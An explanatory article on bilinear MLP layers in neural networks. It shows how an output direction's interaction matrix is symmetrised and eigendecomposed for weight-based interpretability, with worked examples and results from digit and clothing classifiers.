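# Eigendecomposition of Bilinear and Gated MLP Layers for Mechanistic Interpretability

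## What is a bilinear layer?

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that applies two linear maps to its input, multiplies the results element by element, and projects the product to an output. It closely resembles the gated layers in most current language models, but its only nonlinearity is the multiplication. Each output is therefore a quadratic function of the input, and that function can be computed exactly from the weights. This makes the layer attractive for mechanistic interpretability, which seeks to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal mechanisms. Eigendecomposition splits each quadratic function into separate input directions, each of which raises or lowers the output by a calculable amount.

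### The layer's place in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the model computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

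A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately using the same weights. An MLP layer takes the residual stream $x$ at one position and adds its output to it, giving $x + \text{MLP}(x)$. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, estimate that MLP layers hold roughly two-thirds of a typical model's parameters.

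The model ends with the unembedding, a matrix that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual stream with a token's direction is that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is too. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, an MLP layer's direct contribution to the score for "Paris" is therefore the dot product of the layer's output with the "Paris" direction. Image classifiers similarly end with one direction per class. These directions are an obvious place to start when studying what a layer does, because their meaning is already known.

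Researchers can try to explain a model by studying its activations or its weights. An activation is a number that the model computes on a particular input, while a weight stays fixed once training ends. Most interpretability work uses activations. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the activations and look for patterns, which may not hold for other text. Researchers can instead study the weights without running the model on any text, by multiplying its matrices together and inspecting the product.

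Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, only an embedding matrix $W_E$ that turns tokens into vectors and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table that gives, for every token, the score of every possible next token. Training pushes this table towards the statistics of word pairs, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and we can read the scores from it without running the model. Similarly, multiplying the input weights of a later layer by the output weights of an earlier one gives the strength of the connection between them, even if the layers are far apart. Elhage and colleagues used this method to analyze models with one and two attention layers in considerable detail. They could do this because they left out the MLP layers, an omission they called "a major weakness of our work".

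### Why an activation function gets in the way

The standard MLP layer has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = P\,\sigma(Vx).$$

The matrix $V$ maps $x$ to a longer hidden vector, typically with four times as many entries as the residual stream. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts separately on each of these entries, called neurons, and the matrix $P$ projects the result back down. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth function of similar shape. Without $\sigma$, the layer would reduce to the single matrix $PV$, which would be as easy to read as the table of word pairs but could only compute linear maps. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) see two obstacles to working from the weights when $\sigma$ is present. The inputs interact at all orders, and the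 analyst can't use any basis other than the neurons.

A single neuron is enough to show the trouble with the interactions. Suppose it computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, and ask what happens when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. With $x_2 = x_3 = 0$, the output rises by 1. With $x_2 = 1$ it still rises by 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear not to interact. With $x_3 = 1$ instead, the output doesn't rise at all, so $x_3$ cancels the effect of $x_1$. Someone who had measured these pairwise effects and added them up would predict no rise when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. In fact the output rises by 1. The prediction needs a correction for all three inputs together, and in a neuron with a thousand inputs it may need corrections for groups of every size. For GELU the algebra shows the same thing directly, since its power series begins

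$$\text{GELU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac{z^4}{6\sqrt{2\pi}} + \dots$$

and never ends. Here $z$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the $z^4$ term alone contains products of four different inputs.

Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1 before the activation function. Their sum is 0, and ReLU of 0 is 0. But applying ReLU to each neuron first gives 1 and 0, which sum to 1. So a researcher who suspects that the meaningful quantity is a combination of neurons can't trace that combination back through the activation function, and has to analyze each neuron separately, whether or not single neurons mean anything.

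Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains the difficulty by writing the hidden vector of any ReLU layer as $m(x) \odot (Vx)$, where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication and $m(x)$ has a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. The layer would be easy to understand if there were a simple formula for $m(x)$, but the only general way to get $m(x)$ is to run the layer and see which neurons came out positive, which is circular.

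### From gated layers to bilinear layers

A gated layer, or gated linear unit (GLU), brings in a second matrix $W$ and multiplies:

$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(Vx)$ is the gate. In the original version, $\sigma$ was the sigmoid function, whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the gate shrank each entry of $Wx$. SwiGLU instead uses the SiLU function, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, which is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. SwiGLU is the version that matters most in practice, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

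The bilinear layer is what remains after one deletes $\sigma$:

$$\text{Bilinear}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big).$$

Swapping $W$ and $V$ doesn't change the output, so neither factor is really a gate any more. To see how the layers differ, take one hidden neuron with two inputs, whose rows in $W$ and $V$ are $w = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, -1)$. For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the linear maps give $w \cdot x = 2 + 2 = 4$ and $v \cdot x = 6 - 1 = 5$. For $x = (0, 1)$, they give 2 and −1.

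| Layer | Value of the neuron | at $x = (2, 1)$ | at $x = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP with ReLU | $\text{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$ | 5 | 0 |
| GLU with sigmoid gate | $(w \cdot x)\,\text{sigmoid}(v \cdot x)$ | 3.97 | 0.54 |
| SwiGLU | $(w \cdot x)\,\text{SiLU}(v \cdot x)$ | 19.87 | −0.54 |
| Bilinear | $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$ | 20 | −2 |

SwiGLU and the bilinear layer nearly agree when $v \cdot x$ is large and positive, and part ways when it is negative. What sets the bilinear neuron apart is that one can multiply it out:

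$$(x_1 + 2x_2)(3x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ this gives $12 + 10 - 2 = 20$, as in the table. The coefficients 3, 5 and −2 depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input. Arranged in a square array, they form the neuron's interaction matrix, which the eigenvector method decomposes. The three-way correction in the ReLU example can't arise here, because no term contains more than two inputs.

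The second obstacle also goes away, because the matrix $P$ takes weighted sums of neurons, and a weighted sum of quadratic functions is itself quadratic. So the analyst can pick any direction in the output, such as the unembedding direction for one class of image, and get a single quadratic function for it, however many neurons contribute. In Sharkey's terms, the list $m(x)$ is now $Wx$, a linear function given directly by the weights. Layers with bias terms fit the same formula if we append a constant 1 to the input and add the biases to the matrices as an extra column.

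In a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, the bilinear layer performed better than ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

### Features, and what dictionaries leave out

The inputs in the example were single coordinates. In a real model, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers hope to find features, which are directions in the activations that represent something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a negation. The activation vector is then roughly a sum of the features present, each multiplied by a strength.

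Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for features. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is active with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. When two features are active at once, both of their readings drop to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. The activation function therefore probably helps the network in the same place where it makes analysis difficult. Space in the residual stream is also scarce. By Elhage and colleagues'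 count, the MLP layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate overlapping features. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations from the model under study as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, in the hope that the few that remain are features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of SAEs on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

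An SAE works on activations. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that SAE dictionaries describe which features are present, but not how the model forms them or what they go on to do. Weight-based research aims to fill this gap. Suppose SAEs find features for praise and disappointment before an MLP layer and a feature for sarcasm after it. The dictionaries can show that the three occur together, but whether the layer combines praise and disappointment into sarcasm depends on its weights. Researchers have tried to approximate such connections with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes around a given input, but Pearce and colleagues think these methods offer only weak guarantees on other kinds of input.

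Another option is the transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few features. It yields connections between features, but it does so by replacing the layer with a substitute that, like an SAE, depends on its training data.

Sharkey shows that if a bilinear layer's input is $a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots$, where each $f_i$ is a feature and $a_i$ its strength, the output is a sum over pairs of features, in which each pair contributes $a_i a_j$ times a fixed vector computed from the weights. The strength with which the layer connects the pair "praise" and "disappointment" to "sarcasm" would then be a single number, the same for every text. This analysis requires good features to start with. When the input features are unknown and only an output direction is given, Pearce and colleagues use eigenvectors.

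### Where the idea came from

The bilinear layer is older than the transformer. According to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in 2016 and suggested a version without the activation function, which they called bilinear and traced to a 2007 paper on language modelling by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. Shazeer then put the whole family of layers into transformers to improve performance. He had no theory of why the gated versions did well and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for their success as poorly understood.

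In a short, purely theoretical note from May 2023, Lee Sharkey, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability. He derived the three-way array of weights that fully describes a bilinear layer, then used it to write a formula for a one-layer transformer with its MLP layer included, which Elhage and colleagues could not do. The layer multiplies two copies of its input, and each copy can come either directly from the token embedding or through an attention head, so the formula has a separate term for every combination.

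The more speculative half of the note concerns superposition. If networks hold exponentially many features, nobody will ever list them all. Sharkey hoped researchers might instead understand the process that constructs them, much as one can understand a program from its code without tracing every possible run. He suggested a few ways to begin, including examining the largest entries of the array and applying a higher-order version of singular value decomposition, but left open whether any would work.

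Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and Alice Rigg introduced eigendecomposition for a chosen output direction, which was not on Sharkey's list, in a 2024 workshop paper. They tested it on small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, and ran preliminary tests on language models trained on simple children's stories. A follow-up paper, with José Oramas and Sharkey as additional authors, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and added experiments on overfitting, adversarial examples and features from SAEs. The literature remains small. Tarasov and colleagues surveyed tensor methods for language models in 2026 and found only three substantive works on interpretability, one of which was on bilinear MLPs.

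## How are the weights turned into eigenvectors?

Given an output direction $u$, the method uses only the weights to find a list of input directions, each with a number for how strongly it raises or lowers the output along $u$. We write each neuron as a matrix, combine these into a single matrix for $u$, and then find that matrix's eigenvectors.

A layer with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to do this by hand. Neuron 1 has the rows $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 4)$, so it computes $x_1(x_1 + 4x_2) = x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2$. Neuron 2 has $w = v = (0, 1)$, so it computes $x_2^2$. The projection $P$ passes both neurons' outputs through unchanged, and $u = (1, 1)$ adds them, so the output to explain is $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2$.

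### From neurons to one interaction matrix

A bilinear neuron multiplies two dot products, and we can regroup the product so that the weights stand together in the middle:

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = (x^T w)(v^T x) = x^T (w v^T)\, x.$$

The matrix $wv^T$ has the number $w_i v_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, which is the weight that the neuron gives to the product $x_i x_j$. For the two neurons of the example these matrices are

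$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Stacking the matrices of all the neurons gives a three-way array, the interaction tensor $B$, with entries $b_{aij} = w_{ai}v_{aj}$ for neuron $a$ and inputs $i$ and $j$. Fixing $a$ gives back that neuron's matrix. Sharkey notes that fixing $i$ and $j$ instead gives the element-by-element product of column $i$ of $W$ and column $j$ of $V$. This product lists the weight of that input pair in each neuron.

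In a bilinear layer, two axes of $B$ receive the input and the third carries the output, so all three take part in the computation. The three weight matrices of a gated layer can also be stacked into a three-way array, but Tarasov and colleagues point out that this array does not represent an operation, because the axis that numbers the matrices plays no part when the model runs.

The output direction now removes one axis. Multiplying each neuron's matrix by the corresponding entry of $u$ and adding the results gives a single matrix,

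$$Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^T.$$

Sharkey compares this operation to flattening a cube along its height. In the example both entries of $u$ are 1, so the result is the plain sum $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. A real layer also has a projection $P$ after the neurons, so the weight of neuron $a$ is the dot product of $u$ with column $a$ of $P$. This weight is how far the neuron moves the output along $u$. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) builds the same weighted sum and calls it a task-specific interaction operator.

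In practice, we don't need to store $B$. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained has a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per layer. The three weight matrices of one layer contain about 3.1 million numbers, but the tensor, with $P$ multiplied in, would contain $512^3$, or about 134 million. The matrix for one output direction has only $512 \times 512$ entries, and we can compute it directly from the weights.

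### Removing the antisymmetric part

The matrix in the example isn't symmetric, since it has a 4 above the diagonal and a 0 below. The output depends only on the sum of the two, because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number. To use this fact in general, split any square matrix $M$ into two parts:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^T).$$

The first part is symmetric. The second, call it $A$, is antisymmetric, meaning that $A^T = -A$. Now $x^TAx$ is a single number, and a number equals its own transpose, so

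$$x^TAx = (x^TAx)^T = x^TA^Tx = -x^TAx.$$

Only zero equals its own negative. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing for any input, and we can drop it. In the example this moves half of the 4 below the diagonal:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The step applies well beyond bilinear MLPs. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the same identity to treat the matrix behind each feature of a quadratic autoencoder as symmetric. The identity lets us replace a neuron's matrix with a symmetric one that computes the same function, but the original matrix usually isn't symmetric. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) is therefore slightly wrong to conclude that the neuron's matrix is itself symmetric.

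Without this replacement, a matrix may have too few eigenvectors for the next step. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ has just one such direction, $(1, 0)$, which isn't enough to describe a function of two inputs. Symmetrising also removes an arbitrary choice, since swapping $W$ and $V$ transposes every neuron's matrix but leaves its symmetric part unchanged.

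### The eigendecomposition

For symmetric matrices, the spectral theorem guarantees a full set of eigenvectors. If $Q$ is real and symmetric with $d$ rows, there are $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of length 1, and $d$ real numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, such that $Qv_i = \lambda_i v_i$. (From here on, $v$ stands for an eigenvector and no longer for a row of $V$.) The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces, and so is the output:

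$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i v_i^T, \qquad x^TQx = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

In the example, $Q$ maps $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. The eigenvalues are therefore 3 and −1, and scaling the eigenvectors to length 1 gives $v_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The table compares the layer's output, as the model computes it, with the sum of the two eigencomponents.

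| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Layer output | $3(v_1 \cdot x)^2$ | $-1(v_2 \cdot x)^2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The two routes give the same result on every input because the decomposition is only a change of coordinates. Pearce and colleagues consider this one of the method's main advantages because, unlike a sparse autoencoder, it leaves no error term.

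Changing to the eigenvector coordinates removes the cross terms. In the original coordinates the output contains the product $4x_1x_2$, so the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. In the new ones the output is $3(v_1 \cdot x)^2 - (v_2 \cdot x)^2$, so each direction contributes separately. The $v_1$ term can only raise the output, and the $v_2$ term can only lower it. Neither eigencomponent corresponds to a single neuron. A neuron whose two rows point in different directions, like neuron 1, always has a negative eigenvalue in its own symmetrised matrix, but adding other neurons can remove the negative eigenvalue from $Q$.

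### What an eigenvector responds to

Because the dot product is squared, $v$ and $-v$ give the same contribution on every input. An eigenvector's sign is therefore arbitrary, and a numerical library may return either version. The eigenvalue's sign determines whether the component raises or lowers the output.

Because the dot product is squared, an eigenvector with both positive and negative entries can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. The second eigenvector of the example, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, has one entry of each sign. The input $(1, 0)$ overlaps only with the positive entry and $(0, 1)$ only with the negative entry, and each gives a squared dot product of 0.5. The input $(1, 1)$ overlaps with both, and the overlaps cancel to give 0. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The comparison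 is loose because the response grows smoothly with the overlap, but it helps in reading pictures of eigenvectors.

Such pictures show the positive part in blue and the negative part in red. An image that matches either the blue region or the red region activates the component strongly, but an image that matches both does not. For display, Pearce and colleagues (in their first paper) choose the sign that makes the blue part resemble the images with the highest activations. The choice of sign is only a convention, and the red part may hold a second pattern that affects the output just as much.

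Their classifiers also pass the pixels through an embedding matrix before the bilinear layer, so the eigenvectors are in the embedding space. Multiplying an eigenvector by the transpose of the embedding matrix gives its weight on each pixel, which can be drawn as an image. These pixel patterns aren't necessarily perpendicular, even though the eigenvectors are.

### Why the largest eigenvalues come first

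A layer with a 512-dimensional input gives 512 eigencomponents for each output direction, too many to inspect. Researchers sort them by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and keep the first few. No matrix of the same rank is closer to $Q$ than the one built from these components, by the Eckart-Young theorem.

Suppose we keep $k$ components. The error on an input $x$ is the sum of the deleted terms, which can't exceed $|\lambda_{k+1}|$, the magnitude of the largest deleted eigenvalue, times the squared length of $x$. Now let $M$ be any other symmetric matrix of rank $k$, which means that its output depends on only $k$ independent directions of the input. The first $k+1$ eigenvectors of $Q$ span a space of $k+1$ dimensions, so this space must contain some direction that $M$ maps to zero. But $Q$ stretches every direction in this space by a factor of at least $|\lambda_{k+1}|$. The error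 of $M$ is therefore at least $|\lambda_{k+1}|$ on some input of length 1, so its worst-case error over such inputs is no smaller than that of the $k$ components we kept.

In the example, keeping only the eigenvalue 3 replaces $Q$ with a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5. The squared entries of a symmetric matrix always add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which for $Q$ is $9 + 1 = 10$. Dropping the other eigenvalue therefore leaves an error whose squared entries add up to 1.

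"Best" here means closest to the full matrix, with all input directions treated alike. The error on particular inputs varies considerably. For $(1, 1)$ the shortened version gives exactly 6, for $(1, 0)$ it gives 1.5 where the layer gives 1, and for $(1, -1)$ it gives 0 where the layer gives −2. If most real inputs looked like $(1, -1)$, the component with the smaller eigenvalue would matter more. For one figure in their first paper, Pearce and colleagues ranked the eigenvectors by average activation on the data instead of by eigenvalue. This favoured eigenvectors that look like complete images, since those overlap more with the inputs. The most active eigenvector often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so for their digit classifier the two rankings roughly agree at the top. But ranking by activation requires data, so a purely weight-based analysis has to use the eigenvalues.

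### Choosing the output direction

The obvious candidates for $u$ are the unembedding directions of classes or tokens. If $u$ is the unembedding direction for the digit 5 in a classifier with a single bilinear layer, $x^TQx$ is the logit for that digit.

The difference between two output directions is often more informative than either direction alone. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) explain in *Bilinear Decomposition* that the interaction matrix for this difference is the difference of the two outputs' matrices, and is still symmetric. One has to compute its eigenvectors afresh, because they aren't the differences of the original eigenvectors. For a classifier that answers "True" or "False", Pearce and colleagues decompose the "True" direction minus the "False" direction, because the final probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. They also decomposed the direction for the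 token "swim" in a small language model and found eigenvectors that picked up grammar common to all verbs. Subtracting the average unembedding of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "eat", helped remove this shared grammar.

Deep in a model, the unembedding reveals little about what a layer contributes to later layers, so researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the layer's output. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder direction, used to measure the feature's strength, and a decoder direction, used to rebuild the activation. The encoder direction is the right choice for $u$ because its dot product with the layer's output helps determine whether the feature is active. The eigencomponents account for this dot product exactly, but they don't account for the next step, in which the SAEs trained by Pearce and colleagues keep only the 30 largest values for each activation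 and set the others to zero. Whether a feature stays active therefore also depends on the other features' values. Pearce and colleagues also acknowledge that SAE features are learned from a dataset, so the analysis is no longer based on weights alone. The method can be extended to stacked layers by using an eigenvector from a later layer as the output direction for an earlier one.

If a researcher also has features for the input, the interaction strength between two of them, $f$ and $g$, is $f^TQg$. This equals the sum of $\lambda_i(v_i \cdot f)(v_i \cdot g)$ over the eigencomponents. For $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$ in the example, the first component contributes $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and the second contributes $(-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. The total is 2, the off-diagonal entry of $Q$. The negative eigencomponent strengthens this interaction, even though it never raises the output by itself.

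Working one output direction at a time loses no information if the directions span the whole output space, because one can then rebuild the full tensor from their eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors for a single direction are perpendicular to each other, but those for different directions generally overlap, so eigenvectors for the digits 3 and 8 may well share much of a pattern.

### Layers with biases

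Many layers add a constant vector, called a bias, to the output of each linear map before multiplying, which gives $(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c)$. Appending a 1 to the input and each bias to its matrix restores the bilinear form. If $x' = (x, 1)$, $W' = [W; b]$ and $V' = [V; c]$, then $W'x' = Wx + b$ and $V'x' = Vx + c$, so everything above applies to the longer vectors.

The published version of the ICLR paper has a misprint at this point. Pearce and colleagues call the two biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ but print $W' = [W; b_2]$ and $V' = [V; b_2]$, where $W$ should take $b_1$. Anyone who copied the formula would analyse a layer with the same bias on both sides. The appendix, which expands the product, keeps the two apart:

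$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + (c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx) + b \odot c.$$

The first term contains the pairwise interactions, the bracketed term is linear in $x$, and the last term is constant. In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts the value before the activation function, but here it also adds a linear function of the input.

Without biases, the layer can't compute a linear function, because doubling the input quadruples the output, and $x$ and $-x$ give the same result. Adding biases gives each eigenvector an extra entry $\beta$ for the appended 1. Its contribution becomes $\lambda(v \cdot x + \beta)^2$, which can differ for $x$ and $-x$.

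Linear functions do come out in a roundabout form. Suppose a neuron has a single input $x$, with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ on one side and $v = 0$ and $c = 1$ on the other. It computes $x \times 1 = x$. The interaction matrix for $(x, 1)$ has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the eigencomponents give

$$x = \tfrac{1}{4}(x + 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x - 1)^2.$$

Representing a linear function takes two opposing components, so a researcher who finds such a pair in a layer with biases should check whether it only encodes a linear term.

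Pearce and colleagues trained most of their models without biases and report no loss in performance. The exception was a toy classifier that had to compare a similarity score with a learned threshold, where biases helped greatly. In theory, a bilinear layer with biases can approximate every binary logic gate and most mathematical operations, but they found that training often failed to use this capacity and produced quadratic patterns instead of learned constants.

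### When no output direction is available

If nobody knows which output directions matter, the weights themselves can suggest some. Higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey had already proposed for bilinear layers, extends a standard matrix technique to arrays with three or more axes. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version. They write out each output's symmetric interaction matrix as one long row, stack the rows into an ordinary matrix and apply singular value decomposition to it. The result is a series of perpendicular output directions, each with a singular value and an interaction matrix of its own:

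$$B = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i \otimes q_i.$$

The first direction $u_1$ is the unit vector whose interaction matrix has the largest entries overall, and $\sigma_1$ measures their overall size. The second direction is chosen the same way from those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each $q_i$ is symmetric, so one can decompose it into eigenvectors as before.

In the two-neuron example, the rows $(1, 2, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. HOSVD therefore gives neuron 1 as the leading output direction, with singular value 3, and neuron 2 as the second. The direction $(1, 1)$, scaled to length 1, combines the rows into a vector of length only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. HOSVD doesn't identify the sum of the neurons as a direction to study in this layer, so a researcher who cares about the sum has to supply it. For this reason, Pearce and colleagues prefer to start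 from a known output direction when they have one.

They tried HOSVD on a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The leading output direction, with a singular value of 0.63, separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, chiefly 5. Its largest positive and negative eigenvalues are nearly equal in size, at 0.34 and −0.35. The second direction, with a singular value of 0.56, is almost as strong and separates digits by the orientation of their top stroke. HOSVD was given no information about strokes, so it is encouraging that the top two directions have plausible descriptions. These descriptions are their own interpretation of the images, however, and they note that single digits such as 5 and 6 sometimes dominate a direction and that the weaker directions are harder to describe.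 They found the MNIST results no easier to interpret than those from analysing the ten digits separately. They expect HOSVD to be more useful for models with many more output classes, where it would also require more computation.

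## What do the leading eigenvectors show in image classifiers?

Image classifiers are a convenient first test of the method because anyone can look at an eigenvector drawn as an image and judge whether it resembles a digit or a shoe. Pearce and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing in ten classes, such as trousers, coats and sandals. Both are standard datasets with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels.

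Their classifier consists of an embedding matrix for the 784 pixels, one bilinear layer without biases, and an unembedding. They trained the model for 20 to 100 passes over the data, adding random noise to the input images and using weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero. They report that the noise was the only training setting that made much difference to the results.

### Strokes, whole digits and edges

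For MNIST, the leading positive eigenvector of each class either resembles a typical image of the digit or matches one curved segment of it. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each at a slightly different position, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Pearce and colleagues compare the first pair to Gabor filters, striped patterns that image-processing software uses to find lines of a given orientation at a given place. The leading eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom part of the digit, and the second eigenvector for 6 matches the entire digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to strokes that would turn the digit into a different one.

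The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors look less like pictures of clothing, and most respond to edges in one small region, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Neighbouring pixels with opposite weights cancel when both are bright but not when only one is, so the component responds to a boundary but not to plain fabric. Because the dot product is squared, it doesn't matter which side of the boundary is bright.

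In their 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues had already found eigenvectors that show whole digits for 0, 2, 3 and 6 and partial digits for 4 and 5. For clothing, they had found eigenvectors that focus on necks and sleeves. Some of the pictures in that paper are misleading, though. The three images that most strongly activate the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s, presumably because a 4 contains a long upright stroke. Pearce and colleagues expect the first negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this response. So an eigenvector that helps the model recognise a 1 may respond more strongly to another digit, and nobody could tell this from its picture alone. The second positive eigenvector for 1 combines two patterns, since its positive and negative parts resemble 1s with different slants. This does no harm here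 because both patterns are evidence for a 1, but the method doesn't prevent a component from combining unrelated patterns.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, by other researchers, repeats the procedure on a layer with a new, nearly linear gate. Again, a few eigenvalues dominate for each digit. Averaged over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In two-layer models, bilinear layers matched SwiGLU's accuracy on MNIST, at 97.80%, but were less accurate on Fashion-MNIST, at 84.61% against 86.77%.

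### How many components the classifier needs

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit differ noticeably from zero. When Pearce and colleagues removed the rest, leaving only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01%, or one image in a test set of 10,000. They found a similar pattern in models of different widths, although narrow models had fewer important eigenvalues.

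In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues used a model with a 300-dimensional input to the layer and kept the 10 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, positive and negative together. With only 100 of its 3,000 components left, the model lost less than 1% of its accuracy, and the loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. The two papers used different model sizes and training settings, so the gap between 1% and 0.01% doesn't mean that either figure is wrong. Both results support using the size of an eigenvalue to judge a component's importance, at least for the largest eigenvalues.

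However, accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. If the full model gives the correct digit a logit of 9 and the runner-up 4, a shortened model that gives them 7 and 5 still classifies the image correctly. The deleted components may therefore affect the model's confidence, or its output on rare images, without changing the reported accuracy.

MNIST is also easy enough for linear models to solve, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They used SVHN instead, a set of photographs of house numbers. A linear model gets only 23% of these right, compared with 83.8% for a classifier with one bilinear layer and 85.7% for a ReLU network. They then removed about 70% of a three-layer model's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The most important eigenvector for each digit, traced back to the pixels, again looked like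 a typical example of that digit, and the next one often matched the digit's most distinctive stroke. This makes it less likely that the simple structure in the MNIST models comes only from simple data, although telling ten digits apart is still a small task.

### Do different training runs give the same eigenvectors?

Models trained from different random starting weights can reach the same accuracy and still end up with very different weights. If their eigenvectors also differed, a picture of one model's eigenvectors would show little about how such models generally recognise a digit. Pearce and colleagues trained five models of each size and compared the eigenvectors at the same place in the ranking. The leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, which tended to be higher in larger models.

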